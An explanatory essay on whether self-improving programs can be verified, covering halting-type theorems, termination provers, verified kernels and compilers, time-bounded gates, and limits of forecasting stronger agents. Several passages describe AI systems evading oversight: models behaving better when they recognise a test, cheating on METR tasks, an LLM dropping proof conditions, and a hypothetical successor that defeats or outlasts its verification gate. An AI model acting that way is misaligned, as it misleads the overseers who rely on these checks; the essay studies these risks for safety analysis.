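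The first of these answers is less reassuring than it was in 2021 because of how AI systems are now built. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could run any command on their computer, including programs they had just written. CSER's proposal doesn't cover a system that can do this, though the system's designers can still prove things about the software that surrounds it.

CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Valmari's argument implies that no single program is unpredictable in that sense, and people can unintentionally write programs whose outcome no known method can predict. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem was one example until the theorem was proved. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of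 risk.

### Proving that a loop ends

Programmers usually prove that a loop ends by finding a quantity that falls in every round and can't fall forever. Computer scientists call it a ranking function. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this example, in which x and y may start as any whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
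```

If x starts at 2 and y at −3, x climbs to 8 before it falls, and the loop ends after eight rounds. No ranking function of the form ax + by + c can prove that the loop always ends. One round lowers this quantity by ay − b. If a is not zero, some values of y make ay − b negative, so the quantity rises. If a is zero, the quantity falls only when b is negative, but then it has no lower bound, because y can grow as large as we like if x starts large enough.

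Two quantities used in turn do prove that the loop ends. While y is zero or negative, −y falls by one in each round. Once y is positive, x falls by at least one in each round until the loop ends. The proof covers infinitely many starting values, which testing could never do. It assumes that numbers can grow without limit, and Li's team ignores overflow, the error that occurs when a number no longer fits in the memory set aside for it.

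Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) describe Terminator, a tool that finds termination arguments automatically. It keeps a collection of ranking functions, searches for a path through the program that the collection doesn't cover, computes a new ranking function for that path, adds it to the collection, and searches again. The collection must cover any number of consecutive rounds of a loop. If x and y go from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1 and back again, each round lowers one of them, but the loop never ends.

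Cook's team applied Terminator to 23 Windows device drivers of 5,000 to 35,000 lines each. Device drivers are the programs that let an operating system control hardware. The team wanted to prove that certain routines always return control to the operating system, since one that never returns can make the computer stop responding. The tool found eight bugs, and its running time ranged from 5 seconds to 44 hours. In *Proof Pearl*, Hurd later proved in formal logic that a program does terminate if Terminator's analysis succeeds. The proof covers the method but not the tool's code, so a programming mistake could still produce a false verdict.

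Other tools look for endless loops. The simplest evidence of one is a configuration that repeats exactly, but many endless loops never repeat a configuration. For example, if x starts at 1, the loop "while x is not 0, add 1 to y" runs forever, but y changes every round. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) presents Pulse∞, which looks for a repeating condition instead. In this loop, the condition "x = 1" holds after every round, whatever y is, and that is enough to keep the loop going.

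Pulse∞ analysed more than 100 million lines of code and found over 30 previously unknown faults, including one in the Linux kernel. The faults were ordinary. In one multimedia program, a loop over the points of a drawing moved on only if it recognised the type of the current point, so an unfamiliar type made it run forever. Pulse∞ also raised 203 false alarms, so its reports are not yet proofs and a programmer has to check them.

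### How "unknown" avoids the contradiction

The halting theorem does not rule out a tool like Terminator, because the tool may decline to answer. *Proving Program Termination* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2011) points out that the halting problem becomes trivially solvable once "unknown" is an allowed answer, because a tool could give that answer every time. The practical task is to make "unknown" answers rare.

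The diagonal program D can't force such a tool to give a false answer. Suppose D runs the tester to find out whether D will stop on its own text, then runs forever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no" or "unknown". A tester that is never wrong must answer "unknown", so D stops. The tester has missed a fact that any outside observer can see, but it has not given a false answer. Similarly, Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives a correct "yes" or "no" about a behavioural property, but not one that can also answer "unknown".

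A gate that treats "unknown" as a rejection is one of the sound but incomplete gates that demand a proof. How many good successors it rejects depends on the method and on the programs that A proposes. According to *Termination Analysis without the Tears* (2021), methods with strong guarantees about when they will succeed work only on narrow classes of programs, while widely applicable tools such as Terminator offer weak guarantees. A small edit to a program may therefore turn a "yes" into an "unknown" for no obvious reason.

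Li and colleagues show how low the rate of "unknown" can be on a favourable set of problems. In their system, RAINFALL, a language model proposes a ranking function and conventional software checks it. If the check fails, the model gets a description of the error and tries again until the budget runs out. RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 small C programs, or 93%. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of a 2026 software verification competition, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. All 358 programs do terminate, so the other 12 went unproved because of limits in the tools, not because the programs are impossible to analyse. RAINFALL is designed for programs with a single loop, so a successor the size of a coding agent would be much harder to analyse.

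### A kernel and a compiler

Engineers have proved much more than termination about some programs. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares a computer's memory and processor among all the others. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C always behave as a mathematical specification requires. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of low-level code were correct. Under those assumptions, the kernel never crashes and every call to it returns. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools for it, which is far longer than writing the kernel took.

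The seL4 result weakens the argument from arbitrary subroutines. A kernel runs other people's programs, and no algorithm can decide in general whether those programs halt. The proof holds whatever they do, because it concerns how the kernel responds to their requests. Designers could likewise prove that an AI agent's programs can't write to a certain file, even if they know nothing else about those programs. That proof wouldn't cover what the agent does with the access it has.

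seL4's proof assumed that the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, does not introduce errors. Xavier Leroy and colleagues addressed this assumption with CompCert, a C compiler. They proved that the translated program behaves as the source program allows, provided that the source has a well-defined meaning and that the proof's mathematical descriptions of C and the processor's instructions are accurate. The proof took several person-years and is much longer than the compiler's code. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested CompCert and other C compilers with millions of random programs. They found wrong translations in every other compiler, but found faults in CompCert only in parts that the proof did not cover.

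In both projects, engineers wrote the program with the proof in mind, avoiding language features that would have made the proof harder. They also had an exact specification. Faithful translation of a program can be defined mathematically, but there is no such definition of being a better coding agent. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may not capture what the designer wanted.

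### Are typical programs easy to predict?

If undecidable cases were rare, we might not need careful design, because a method that works on nearly all programs would do. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov 2013, first appeared in 2006) seems to offer such a method for Turing machines with n internal states and a tape that has a left end but no right end. The method correctly decides halting for a share of these machines that approaches 100% as n grows, and it needs to run each machine for at most n steps.

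The method succeeds because almost every large machine falls off the left end of its tape before it halts or repeats a state, behaviour that Hamkins and Miasnikov call "both typical and trivial". A randomly chosen machine with very many states usually enters a new state at each early step, and its next move is then equally likely to be left or right. Its position therefore behaves like a random walk, and a random walk that starts at the left end eventually steps off it with probability 1.

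The result does not carry over to machines whose tape is endless in both directions, because they have no edge to fall off. About 13.5% of those machines are also trivially easy, because none of their instructions leads to the halting state. As of 2015, nobody knew whether some method could settle nearly all the rest. Valmari describes results like this as "an anomaly stealing the result", and gives a similar example of a version of C++ in which a program stops at once unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. Almost every program in this language halts, and a tester can see that by counting spaces, but the programs that do any work are as hard to predict as before.

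Other definitions of "typical" give the opposite answer. Valmari considers languages in which, for every program, longer copies that halt on the same inputs make up a fixed share of all programs of each large size. The diagonal program for a given tester has such copies, and the tester fails on all of them, so its failures never shrink to a negligible share. Valmari could not establish whether C++ is such a language. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) proves a similar result for languages that express every result about as briefly as any other language could. In these languages, every method for deciding halting, even one that makes random choices, gives a wrong answer or none on a share of programs that doesn't shrink to zero.

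Calude and Stay (2008) show in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* how to compute, for any k, a time T such that a program still running at T will halt later with probability below 2^(−k). For k = 10, that probability is less than one in a thousand. This seems to mean that after a long enough wait we can safely conclude that a program will never stop.

But the probability depends on the distribution of running times that Calude and Stay assume, and any such distribution must give little weight to very long times. Valmari points out that the bound follows from this weighting alone. Suppose we changed a language so that every program waited a trillion steps before doing anything. Every program that halts would then halt late, yet their formula could still give a T far below a trillion and a tiny probability of halting after T.

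Calude and Stay also prove, without choosing a distribution, that after a threshold there are very few moments at which a program of a given length could stop. This doesn't make stopping unlikely, since a program that halts needs only one such moment. The threshold is also enormous. In one language they mention, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, takes 3,484 bits, and its threshold would exceed 2^6969 steps. They acknowledge that such computations are hopeless in practice and that the results depend on the choice of machine.

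These averages don't describe the successors A would propose. A doesn't draw programs at random, and a random program would almost never be a working coding agent. Knowing what share of all programs is easy to predict would therefore tell us little about B.

### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

The reply from design is weaker for present AI systems. Engineers choose a language model's architecture, training data and training procedure, but training sets its billions of weights. Klein's team could explain why each line of the kernel was there, and turned those reasons into a proof. Training produces no such explanation for a weight. Developers can still verify the ordinary code around a model, such as the code that controls its permissions, but they judge the model's behaviour mainly by testing it. These tests can mislead them, because a model can respond differently when it appears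 to be under test.

In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Training against this behaviour cut its rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

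Suppose, for example, that B misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the gate will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%, a tenth of the true figure. If it recognises every test, the gate will measure zero, and running more tests of the same kind won't change that.

Cheating distorts measurements in another way. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR found that one model's horizon was longer when runs in which it cheated counted as successes rather than failures. A gate that compares A with B by such a score could therefore accept or reject B depending on how cheating is scored.

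These cases loosely resemble the diagonal program, because the behaviour being tested depends on the test. A diagonal program runs an exact copy of the predictor on its own text and does the opposite of what the copy predicts. The models in these studies had no copy of the full evaluation and did not compute its result. They responded to signs of a test, or found a way to score well without doing the task. A test without those signs could still predict a model's behaviour correctly, and no theorem rules out building one. Whether testers can keep building such tests as models get better at spotting them is an empirical question.

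Optimisation can find a gate's errors without any diagonal program, even if those errors are rare among ordinary programs. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts one harmful candidate in 1,000, and that its errors are independent. If A submits 5,000 harmful candidates, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. Training a successor directly on the gate's tests can have a similar effect, because it favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that the tests wrongly count as success.

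RAINFALL's designers had to deal with a small version of this problem. A language model could make a proof easier by changing the program it is supposed to analyse, or by leaving out conditions that the proof must establish. Li and colleagues report seeing such omissions in their experiments. Before it examines the proof, their checker therefore compares the returned program with the original and confirms that no condition is missing. This exact comparison is possible because the task forbids any change to what the original program does. A gate for a general coding agent has no such original, because B is supposed to differ from A.

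## Does a time limit make prediction possible?

A designer who has no control over B's form can still choose which question to ask about it. No general method can answer "Will B ever output 1 on the input 0?" But the designer can answer "Will B output 1 on the input 0 within a million steps?" by running B for a million steps. The check always finishes, because the gate stops B at the limit if B hasn't already stopped. As the mathematician Gregory Chaitin says of the halting problem in *A Century of Controversy over the Foundations of Mathematics*, "If you put a time limit, it's very easy."

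Any question about what B does on one input within T steps is therefore decidable. A step limit fixed before the check is called a bounded horizon. The halting theorem concerns only runs without a limit, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on running time. The check takes little more time than the run itself. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) cites a standard result that a universal machine can simulate T steps of any program in at most about T log T steps of its own. If the program hasn't finished within T steps, the machine outputs a special failure symbol.

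### Why the diagonal program fails

Moser and colleagues use this idea to recover the guarantee that their first two theorems rule out. They replace the score J with a timed score J_T, which is 1 if a program outputs 1 on the input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Their searcher also considers at most N proposals and gives the generator at most G steps to produce each one. It first runs A for up to T steps to find A's timed score. Then it takes the proposals in order, skips any that the generator doesn't deliver in time, and runs each of the others for up to T steps. It returns the first one that scores higher than A, or reports that it found none.

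Their Theorem 3 states that this searcher always finishes and returns only programs with a higher timed score than A. If the generator delivers all N proposals in time and at least one has a higher timed score than A, the searcher returns one that does. With 100 proposals and each limit set to a million steps, the search simulates at most 201 million steps. Moser's team also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

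The earlier successor B defeated every gate by running the gate on itself and doing the opposite. Suppose the gate now runs B for up to T steps. If B finished within that limit, in n steps, those steps would have to include running the gate, which would carry out all n steps of B in addition to its other work. That takes more than n steps, so B can't finish within the limit. Its timed score is 0, and the gate correctly rejects it.

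B does eventually finish. The copy of the gate inside B reaches its own time limit and rejects B, and B then outputs 1. The gate has therefore rejected a real improvement under the unlimited score J, as Theorem 1 implies. The time limit makes the gate correct, but about a different score than J.

This protection relies on the gate being slower than the programs it checks. If a gate could predict B's result in far fewer steps than B takes, B would have time to run the gate and do the opposite of what it predicted.

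### Limits that grow

Moser and colleagues point out that the limits T, N and G can vary with A and the generator in any way the gate can compute. The gate first calculates the limits and then runs the same search. It might allow 1,000 steps for each character of A's text, or double the allowance with each new version of A. The method still works if the limits grow enormously fast, although the search may then take too long to be useful.

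The gate can't use a time limit that no program can compute. One such limit is the longest time that any halting program of B's length takes on the input 0. This is a definite number, since there are finitely many programs of that length. If the gate could calculate it for every B, it could run B for that long and conclude that a B still running would never stop, which would solve the halting problem. The gate can therefore predict what B does within a limit it can work out beforehand, but it can't in general predict behaviour that may occur after any such limit.

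A time limit alone also isn't enough when an agent interacts with its surroundings. Moser's team extends Theorem 3 to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again for a fixed number of rounds. They assume a finite choice of actions and observations, a limit on the agent's computing in each round, and probabilities and rewards that are computable fractions. The gate can then calculate the agent's expected reward exactly by working through every possible history. With ten possible observations per round and 20 rounds, there may be 10^20 histories. If the rewards can be arbitrary computable real numbers, the gate can approximate each agent's expected reward to any precision, but no general method can decide whether one agent's is strictly greater than another's, because the two might be equal. The gate could instead accept B only when its approximations prove that B's expected reward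 is higher by a chosen margin.

### Isn't every real computer finite?

The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so someone might object that it never mattered in practice. The theorem indeed doesn't apply to a computer with fixed memory, where every endless run is a loop. *The Halting Paradox* (2019) gives a way to detect such a loop on a computer with n bits of memory, which has at most 2^n states. Another n bits are added to count the program's steps. If the program hasn't halted after 2^n steps, it never will.

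A predictor needn't always wait that long. It can run two copies of the program, one twice as fast as the other, and compare their states as they go. Suppose the program takes four steps to enter a loop and the loop is six steps long. When the slow copy has taken six steps, the fast one has taken twelve. Both are inside the loop and one lap apart, so their states match. This method finds a short loop quickly, whatever the size of the memory.

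But a program need not have a short loop. It can treat its memory as one long binary number and keep adding 1, which takes it through every state before any state recurs. For the kilobyte of memory mentioned earlier, the number of states is

2^8192 ≈ 10^(8192 × 0.30103) ≈ 10^2466.

A computer performing 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps by now. The counter would need only one more kilobyte of memory, so the obstacle is time. The question is decidable in principle, but the procedure is useless for programs like this one.

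Whether a program halts on a finite computer is also a different question from whether it halts with unlimited memory. *The Halting Paradox* notes that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem needs ever more memory, because the numbers keep growing. On a kilobyte machine the search would soon run out of room, and we would learn nothing about the theorem from what it did next. Cycle detection also assumes that the program receives no new input. If B reads messages, it can return to an earlier state and then do something different because the next message is different. If B can rent more storage, its memory doesn't have the fixed size that cycle detection requires.

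### One input or all of them

So far the gate has checked one input. To guarantee something about B's first T steps on every input, it could run B on all of them. B can read at most T bits in T steps, so the number of cases is finite, but it doubles with each bit. At a billion runs a second, testing all 32-bit inputs would take about four seconds, and testing all 64-bit inputs would take about 585 years. A message of 20 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10^48 possible values.

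Perhaps a cleverer method could avoid most of these runs. Complexity theory, which studies how the cost of solving a problem grows with the length of the question, gives partial answers. The length depends on how we write T. A million takes a million marks as a tally but only 20 binary digits. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, set out how hard the problem becomes in each case:

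| Question about a program | How T is written | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does it accept this input within T steps? | Binary digits | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is there an input that it accepts within T steps? | Tally | NP-complete |
| Is there an input that it accepts within T steps? | Binary digits | NEXP-complete |
| Is there an input that it ever accepts? | No limit | Undecidable |

"Complete" means at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Mathematicians have proved that no method can always solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in time limited to a fixed power of the question's length. Since each extra binary digit roughly doubles T, running the program already takes time exponential in that length, and no general shortcut reduces it to a fixed power.

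The NP-complete case is less certain. A single run can confirm that the program accepts a given input, but nobody knows a method that always finds such an input efficiently. Most researchers believe there is none, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete problems are the corresponding case for exponentially long runs.

Bund and colleagues separate a program's running time from the number of runs needed to predict its output. They ask what one can conclude about the output when some input bits are unknown, a problem that arises in electronics when a signal fails to settle at 0 or 1 in time. If the program runs in polynomial time and the number of unknown bits grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, trying every combination takes only polynomial time. If any number of bits may be unknown, the problem is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for claims about all inputs. For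 programs that may run exponentially long, the problem is EXPTIME-complete even with one unknown bit, although trying both values takes only two runs.

### Checking every input at once

These results describe the worst case, and many useful programs are much easier. Bounded model checking takes advantage of this by turning a program and all its possible inputs into one logical formula. *CBMC* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes a tool of that name that does this for C programs. The tool replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of its body, then writes a formula that is true only for a run that breaks a stated rule. A second program, called a solver, looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds give an input that triggers the fault. If there are none, no run within the limit breaks the rule.

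Their first example is a function that returns the absolute value of a signed 32-bit whole number by changing the sign of negative ones. It fails on exactly one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, −2,147,483,648, because the largest such number is 2,147,483,647. A random test would almost certainly miss this input. The solver found it in about four milliseconds, using a formula with 221 variables. In an earlier run on the same function, CBMC had reported success only because nobody had yet given it a rule to check.

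The limit on loops matters too. In another of their examples, a program that locks and unlocks a resource, CBMC finds the fault when it copies the loop twice but not when it copies it once. The tool can also check whether any run would need more rounds than the limit allows. For a search that repeatedly halves a list of 16 entries, a limit of six was enough to show that no run needs more, so the bounded check became a proof about every run. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024) describes a similar tool that raises the limit by one round at a time and, by this method, declares a program correct only once it has copied out every loop in full.

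Such tools find faults in working software. *Kani* (2026) reports that Kani, a checker for the programming language Rust, found eleven bugs in four production codebases that had been missed by testing, including fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. A campaign to check Rust's standard library with Kani has produced more than 16,000 harnesses, small programs that each set up one check. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) notes that some harnesses limit the size of the inputs so that the check can finish, so the proof covers only inputs within that limit. It also notes that every result depends on the checking tools themselves being free of errors.

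For A and B, this means a gate could check a short filter or a permission system on all inputs up to some size, and could often prove that the size limit makes no difference. A whole coding agent with a language model inside is far too large for this kind of formula, so the gate would have to test the agent on chosen tasks under a time limit. Theorem 3 still applies to the timed score on those tasks.

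### A rising score and a worsening agent

A guarantee about the timed score can mislead over many updates, even if the gate is always right about that score. Moser and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2, and an example with ten tasks shows how it happens. An agent solves a task if it outputs 1. The timed score is the number of tasks it solves within T steps, and the true score is the number it solves with no time limit.

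The first agent solves all ten tasks, but idles for T + 1 steps before each answer. Its timed score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update then changes how the agent handles two of the slow tasks. The new agent solves one of them at once and gets the other wrong.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
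| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that compares timed scores accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by that measure. Yet the final agent solves half as many tasks as the first. No agent in the series runs the gate or tries to deceive it, so the time limit that defeats the diagonal program does not help here.

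Whether this counts as a loss depends on how long users will wait for an answer. If they give up after T steps, the first agent is useless to them and every update is a real improvement. The timed score is misleading only if someone would have waited for the slow answers.

Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short limit for each round and repeating the evaluation with a larger one from time to time. Suppose that after five updates the gate allows 10T steps. The slow answers now count, and the first agent solves ten tasks while the latest solves five. The gate needs a saved copy of the first agent for this comparison, because a score of five on its own wouldn't show that anything had been lost. If a long check takes ten times as long as a short one and follows every tenth round, it doubles the total time spent on checking.

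An agent that idles for 10T + 1 steps would also escape the long check. If the gate keeps raising the limit, it will eventually cover any fixed delay, but later agents may idle for longer. Moser's team leaves open how fast the true score can fall if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of long checks.

Some behaviour appears only after many requests. Suppose B handles its first 1,000 requests correctly and deletes a file on the next one. If the gate starts a fresh copy of B for each task, no copy ever reaches request 1,001, however many steps the gate allows. B's operators could close this gap by also starting a fresh copy for each request and stopping it after T steps. B then couldn't count its requests or do anything after the point at which the check ended. If B can read a clock, it could still act on the date, so the gate would have to treat the date as part of the input,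 and each extra bit of the date would double the number of cases.

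## Can a more capable successor be forecast faster than by running it?

A gate with a time limit can check what B does within that limit by running B. If B needs a month for a task, the check also takes a month. Svozil (2018), in *Undecidability everywhere?*, points out that anyone can in principle predict a finite computation by simulating it, and asks whether the forecast could arrive soon enough to be useful. For a single method that must work on every program, the answer is essentially no, which follows from a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965.

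### A diagonal program with a clock

The time hierarchy theorem proves the earlier remark that a gate much faster than B would leave B time to consult it and do the opposite of what the gate predicts.

Suppose someone has written a predictor called `quick`. Given a program p, an input w and a limit T, it returns "yes" if p outputs 1 on w within T steps, and "no" otherwise. It is always right, and when T is much larger than the texts of p and w, it needs at most T/10 steps. Anyone who has `quick` can write this program:

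```
D(p):
    n = the number of characters in p
    T = n × n × n
    if quick(p, p, T) = "yes":
        output 0
    else:
        output 1
```

We can add comments to D until its text is 10,000 characters long, then run D on that text. T is now 10^12. `quick` answers within 10^11 steps, and counting characters and multiplying take very few more, so D finishes well inside the limit. If `quick` returned "yes", D outputs 0, and if it returned "no", D outputs 1 in time. The forecast is false either way, so `quick` can't exist.

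This proof differs from the halting proof because D must finish within the time limit T in the question. A predictor that takes longer than T avoids the contradiction, as the time-limited gate did.

The general theorem concerns a time limit f(n) that grows with the input length n. If a program can compute f(n) within that limit, then some yes-or-no problem can be solved in roughly f(n) log f(n) steps, but not in a number of steps that becomes negligible compared with f(n) as n grows. The condition on f matters because, as Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently showed, there are artificial limits for which even a vast increase in time lets programs solve nothing new.

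The theorem rules out a general shortcut, but it doesn't show that any particular program lacks one. A formula can replace the long sum from 1 to 1,000,000, and even D has a shortcut, since anybody who has run it once can write down the result. Any single question has a trivial shortcut, just as it is trivially decidable, so a claim that no shortcut exists makes sense only for a whole family of inputs. The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time in seconds, so a computer ten times as fast as B's can run B in full and still finish first.

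### Forecasting one's own decision

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the same argument to decisions. He models a decider as a machine that answers yes-or-no questions, and counts a failure to answer within T steps as "no". For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point must fight. Let f(d, k) be decider d's answer to question k, and let g(k) be the opposite of f(k, k). If a machine could compute f within T steps, a machine could also compute g within T steps, so g would be one of the deciders, say number n. But then g's answer to question n would have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. Any general method of forecasting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than T steps.

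People may try to forecast their own decisions. Lloyd thinks they feel free, even if physics determines their choices, because in general they can't know what they will decide until they have thought it through. He also writes that predicting someone's decisions takes, "on average", at least as much computation as making them. His proof doesn't establish this, because it shows only that each general method is slow for some decisions. A waiter, for example, needs almost no effort to predict the order of a customer who always has the soup.

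### A computation that seems to have no shortcut

Suppose a computer starts with 2 and repeatedly squares the number, keeping the remainder after division by 77. Ten rounds give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each round depends on the result of the previous one, so ten computers would be hardly any faster than one.

Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip the rounds. She multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60. The remainders of the powers of 2 on division by 77 repeat every 60 powers, so only the remainder of the exponent on division by 60 matters. After ten rounds the exponent is 2^10, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the tenth result is 2^4, or 16.

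Cryptographers use the same procedure with numbers hundreds of digits long, whose factors they keep secret. Without the factors, the only known way to reach the billionth result is to do about a billion squarings in turn, however many processors are available. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way. A fast method of finding the factors would provide one, and there might be another that doesn't need them. A proof that many processors can't help would settle an open question in complexity theory, whether every problem that one processor can solve efficiently can be solved much faster with many.

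If B's work is a chain of this kind, extra computers let A test B on many tasks at once, but they don't make any single task faster. A designer may still be able to forecast B faster than an outsider could, because A might know a shortcut equivalent to knowing the factors.

### Computational irreducibility

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) calls a process computationally irreducible if its outcome can be found only by following it step by step. He suggests that most physical questions may be of this kind.

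His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest have a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, and at every step each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Rule 254 turns a cell to 1 if any of the three cells is 1. A single 1 spreads by one cell on each side at every step, so we can tell without running the rule that there will be 2,000,001 ones after a million steps. Rule 110, by contrast, can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row.

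Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science* that nothing can systematically outrun a system like rule 110. Such a system can imitate any other, including the forecaster, so a successful forecaster would have to outrun itself. But imitation takes extra steps, so the argument doesn't rule out every speedup. If the system needs 100 steps to imitate one step of the forecaster, a forecaster twice as fast as the system produces no contradiction. Like the time hierarchy theorem, the argument also applies only to methods that work from every starting row.

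The evidence that irreducibility is common is weaker. Universal computers can be built out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, and hard spheres bouncing off obstacles, but Wolfram himself called these constructions "arcane". His other evidence was that scientists study many systems only by simulation and know few shortcuts, which would also be true if shortcuts existed that nobody had found. A formal definition doesn't settle how common irreducibility is. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) proves that irreducible systems have no significant shortcut from almost all starting states, but its definition of "irreducible" already includes this, and it is still hard to show that a given system fits the definition.

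### Predicting the outline

Exact forecasts are often unnecessary. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler descriptions of the 256 automata. They cut the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one symbol. Then they searched for a second automaton that could update the symbols in one step to match N steps of the original.

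For rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns, they used blocks of three cells and wrote 1 for a block only if all three cells were 1. The summaries follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1, so a stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end per step. Suppose a row has only 20 solid blocks, all adjacent, making 60 cells. They will be gone after 10 steps of rule 128, or 30 steps of rule 146, and we know this without computing the disorder around them.

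Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, made by swapping left and right or 0 and 1. Twelve of these look random, but rule 154 and its variants settle into regular patterns, so the method can fail even on rules with regular behaviour.

The figure of 240 overstates how much became predictable, because a summary may follow a rule that is as hard to predict as the original, and some summaries carry very little information. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be provably irreducible, and one of its summaries follows rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. That summary assigns 1 to the string 01010 and 0 to every other block of five cells. Rule 110 never generates 01010, so the forecast is only that the string will not appear after the starting row. Physicists would learn little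 from this, but a gate might require a guarantee of the same form, that some string will never appear in B's output.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, repeated the search with a method that abandons a summary as soon as it leads to a conflict. On a laptop, they checked every block size up to seven. Trying all the summaries at size seven would have taken about 10^27 years. They found no summary for the original 16 rules or for four others, rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. They presume that these four need larger blocks. Another possible reason is that they considered only summaries with two symbols, while Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed more. It was still unknown whether the original 16 have any summary.

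The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. The essay *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) concludes from this and similar cases that irreducibility only "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". That goes too far. Whether a computation running on rule 110 ever finishes is a question with only two answers, yet no choice of variables makes it decidable for every starting row. Finding good variables is also hard. Svozil cites a theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no mechanical procedure can work out the rule behind every computable system by watching its behaviour.

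### Stronger players and unknown moves

In the cases so far, A could at least run B and wait. But if B's computer is 1,000 times as fast as A's, A needs nearly 17 hours to reproduce an answer that takes B one minute. B may also draw on a database that A can't open or, as Popper's argument implies, on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge met a similar problem when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, developed the idea into a principle. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives a version in which less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The usual example is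 Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play them yourself and be as good as Deep Blue. Anyone who plays worse must therefore fail to predict some of its moves.

A comment on the Arbital entry objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true, but it would take far too long, so the principle applies to forecasters with limited time. Under the principle, a novice could still foresee nine moves in ten, such as obvious recaptures, and lose because of the tenth.

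You may be confident about the result of a chess game even if you can't predict the moves. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a probability of 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. Your forecasts for the next move are the same for both players, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against RandomBlue. You know that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win, so a surprising move from it is probably a strong one that you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

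The confidence therefore depends on knowing the player's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal was to win because they wrote the procedure that scored positions. If one of them had reversed the sign of the score, the program would have chosen losing moves, and better search would have made it lose more reliably. Greater capability makes B more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is. Whether that goal matches A's is a separate question, and for a trained model we can't answer it by reading the code. We can still know some things about a system without knowing its goal. In LessWrong's example, we could guess that an alien machine's superconducting cables are there to carry electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the machine was for.

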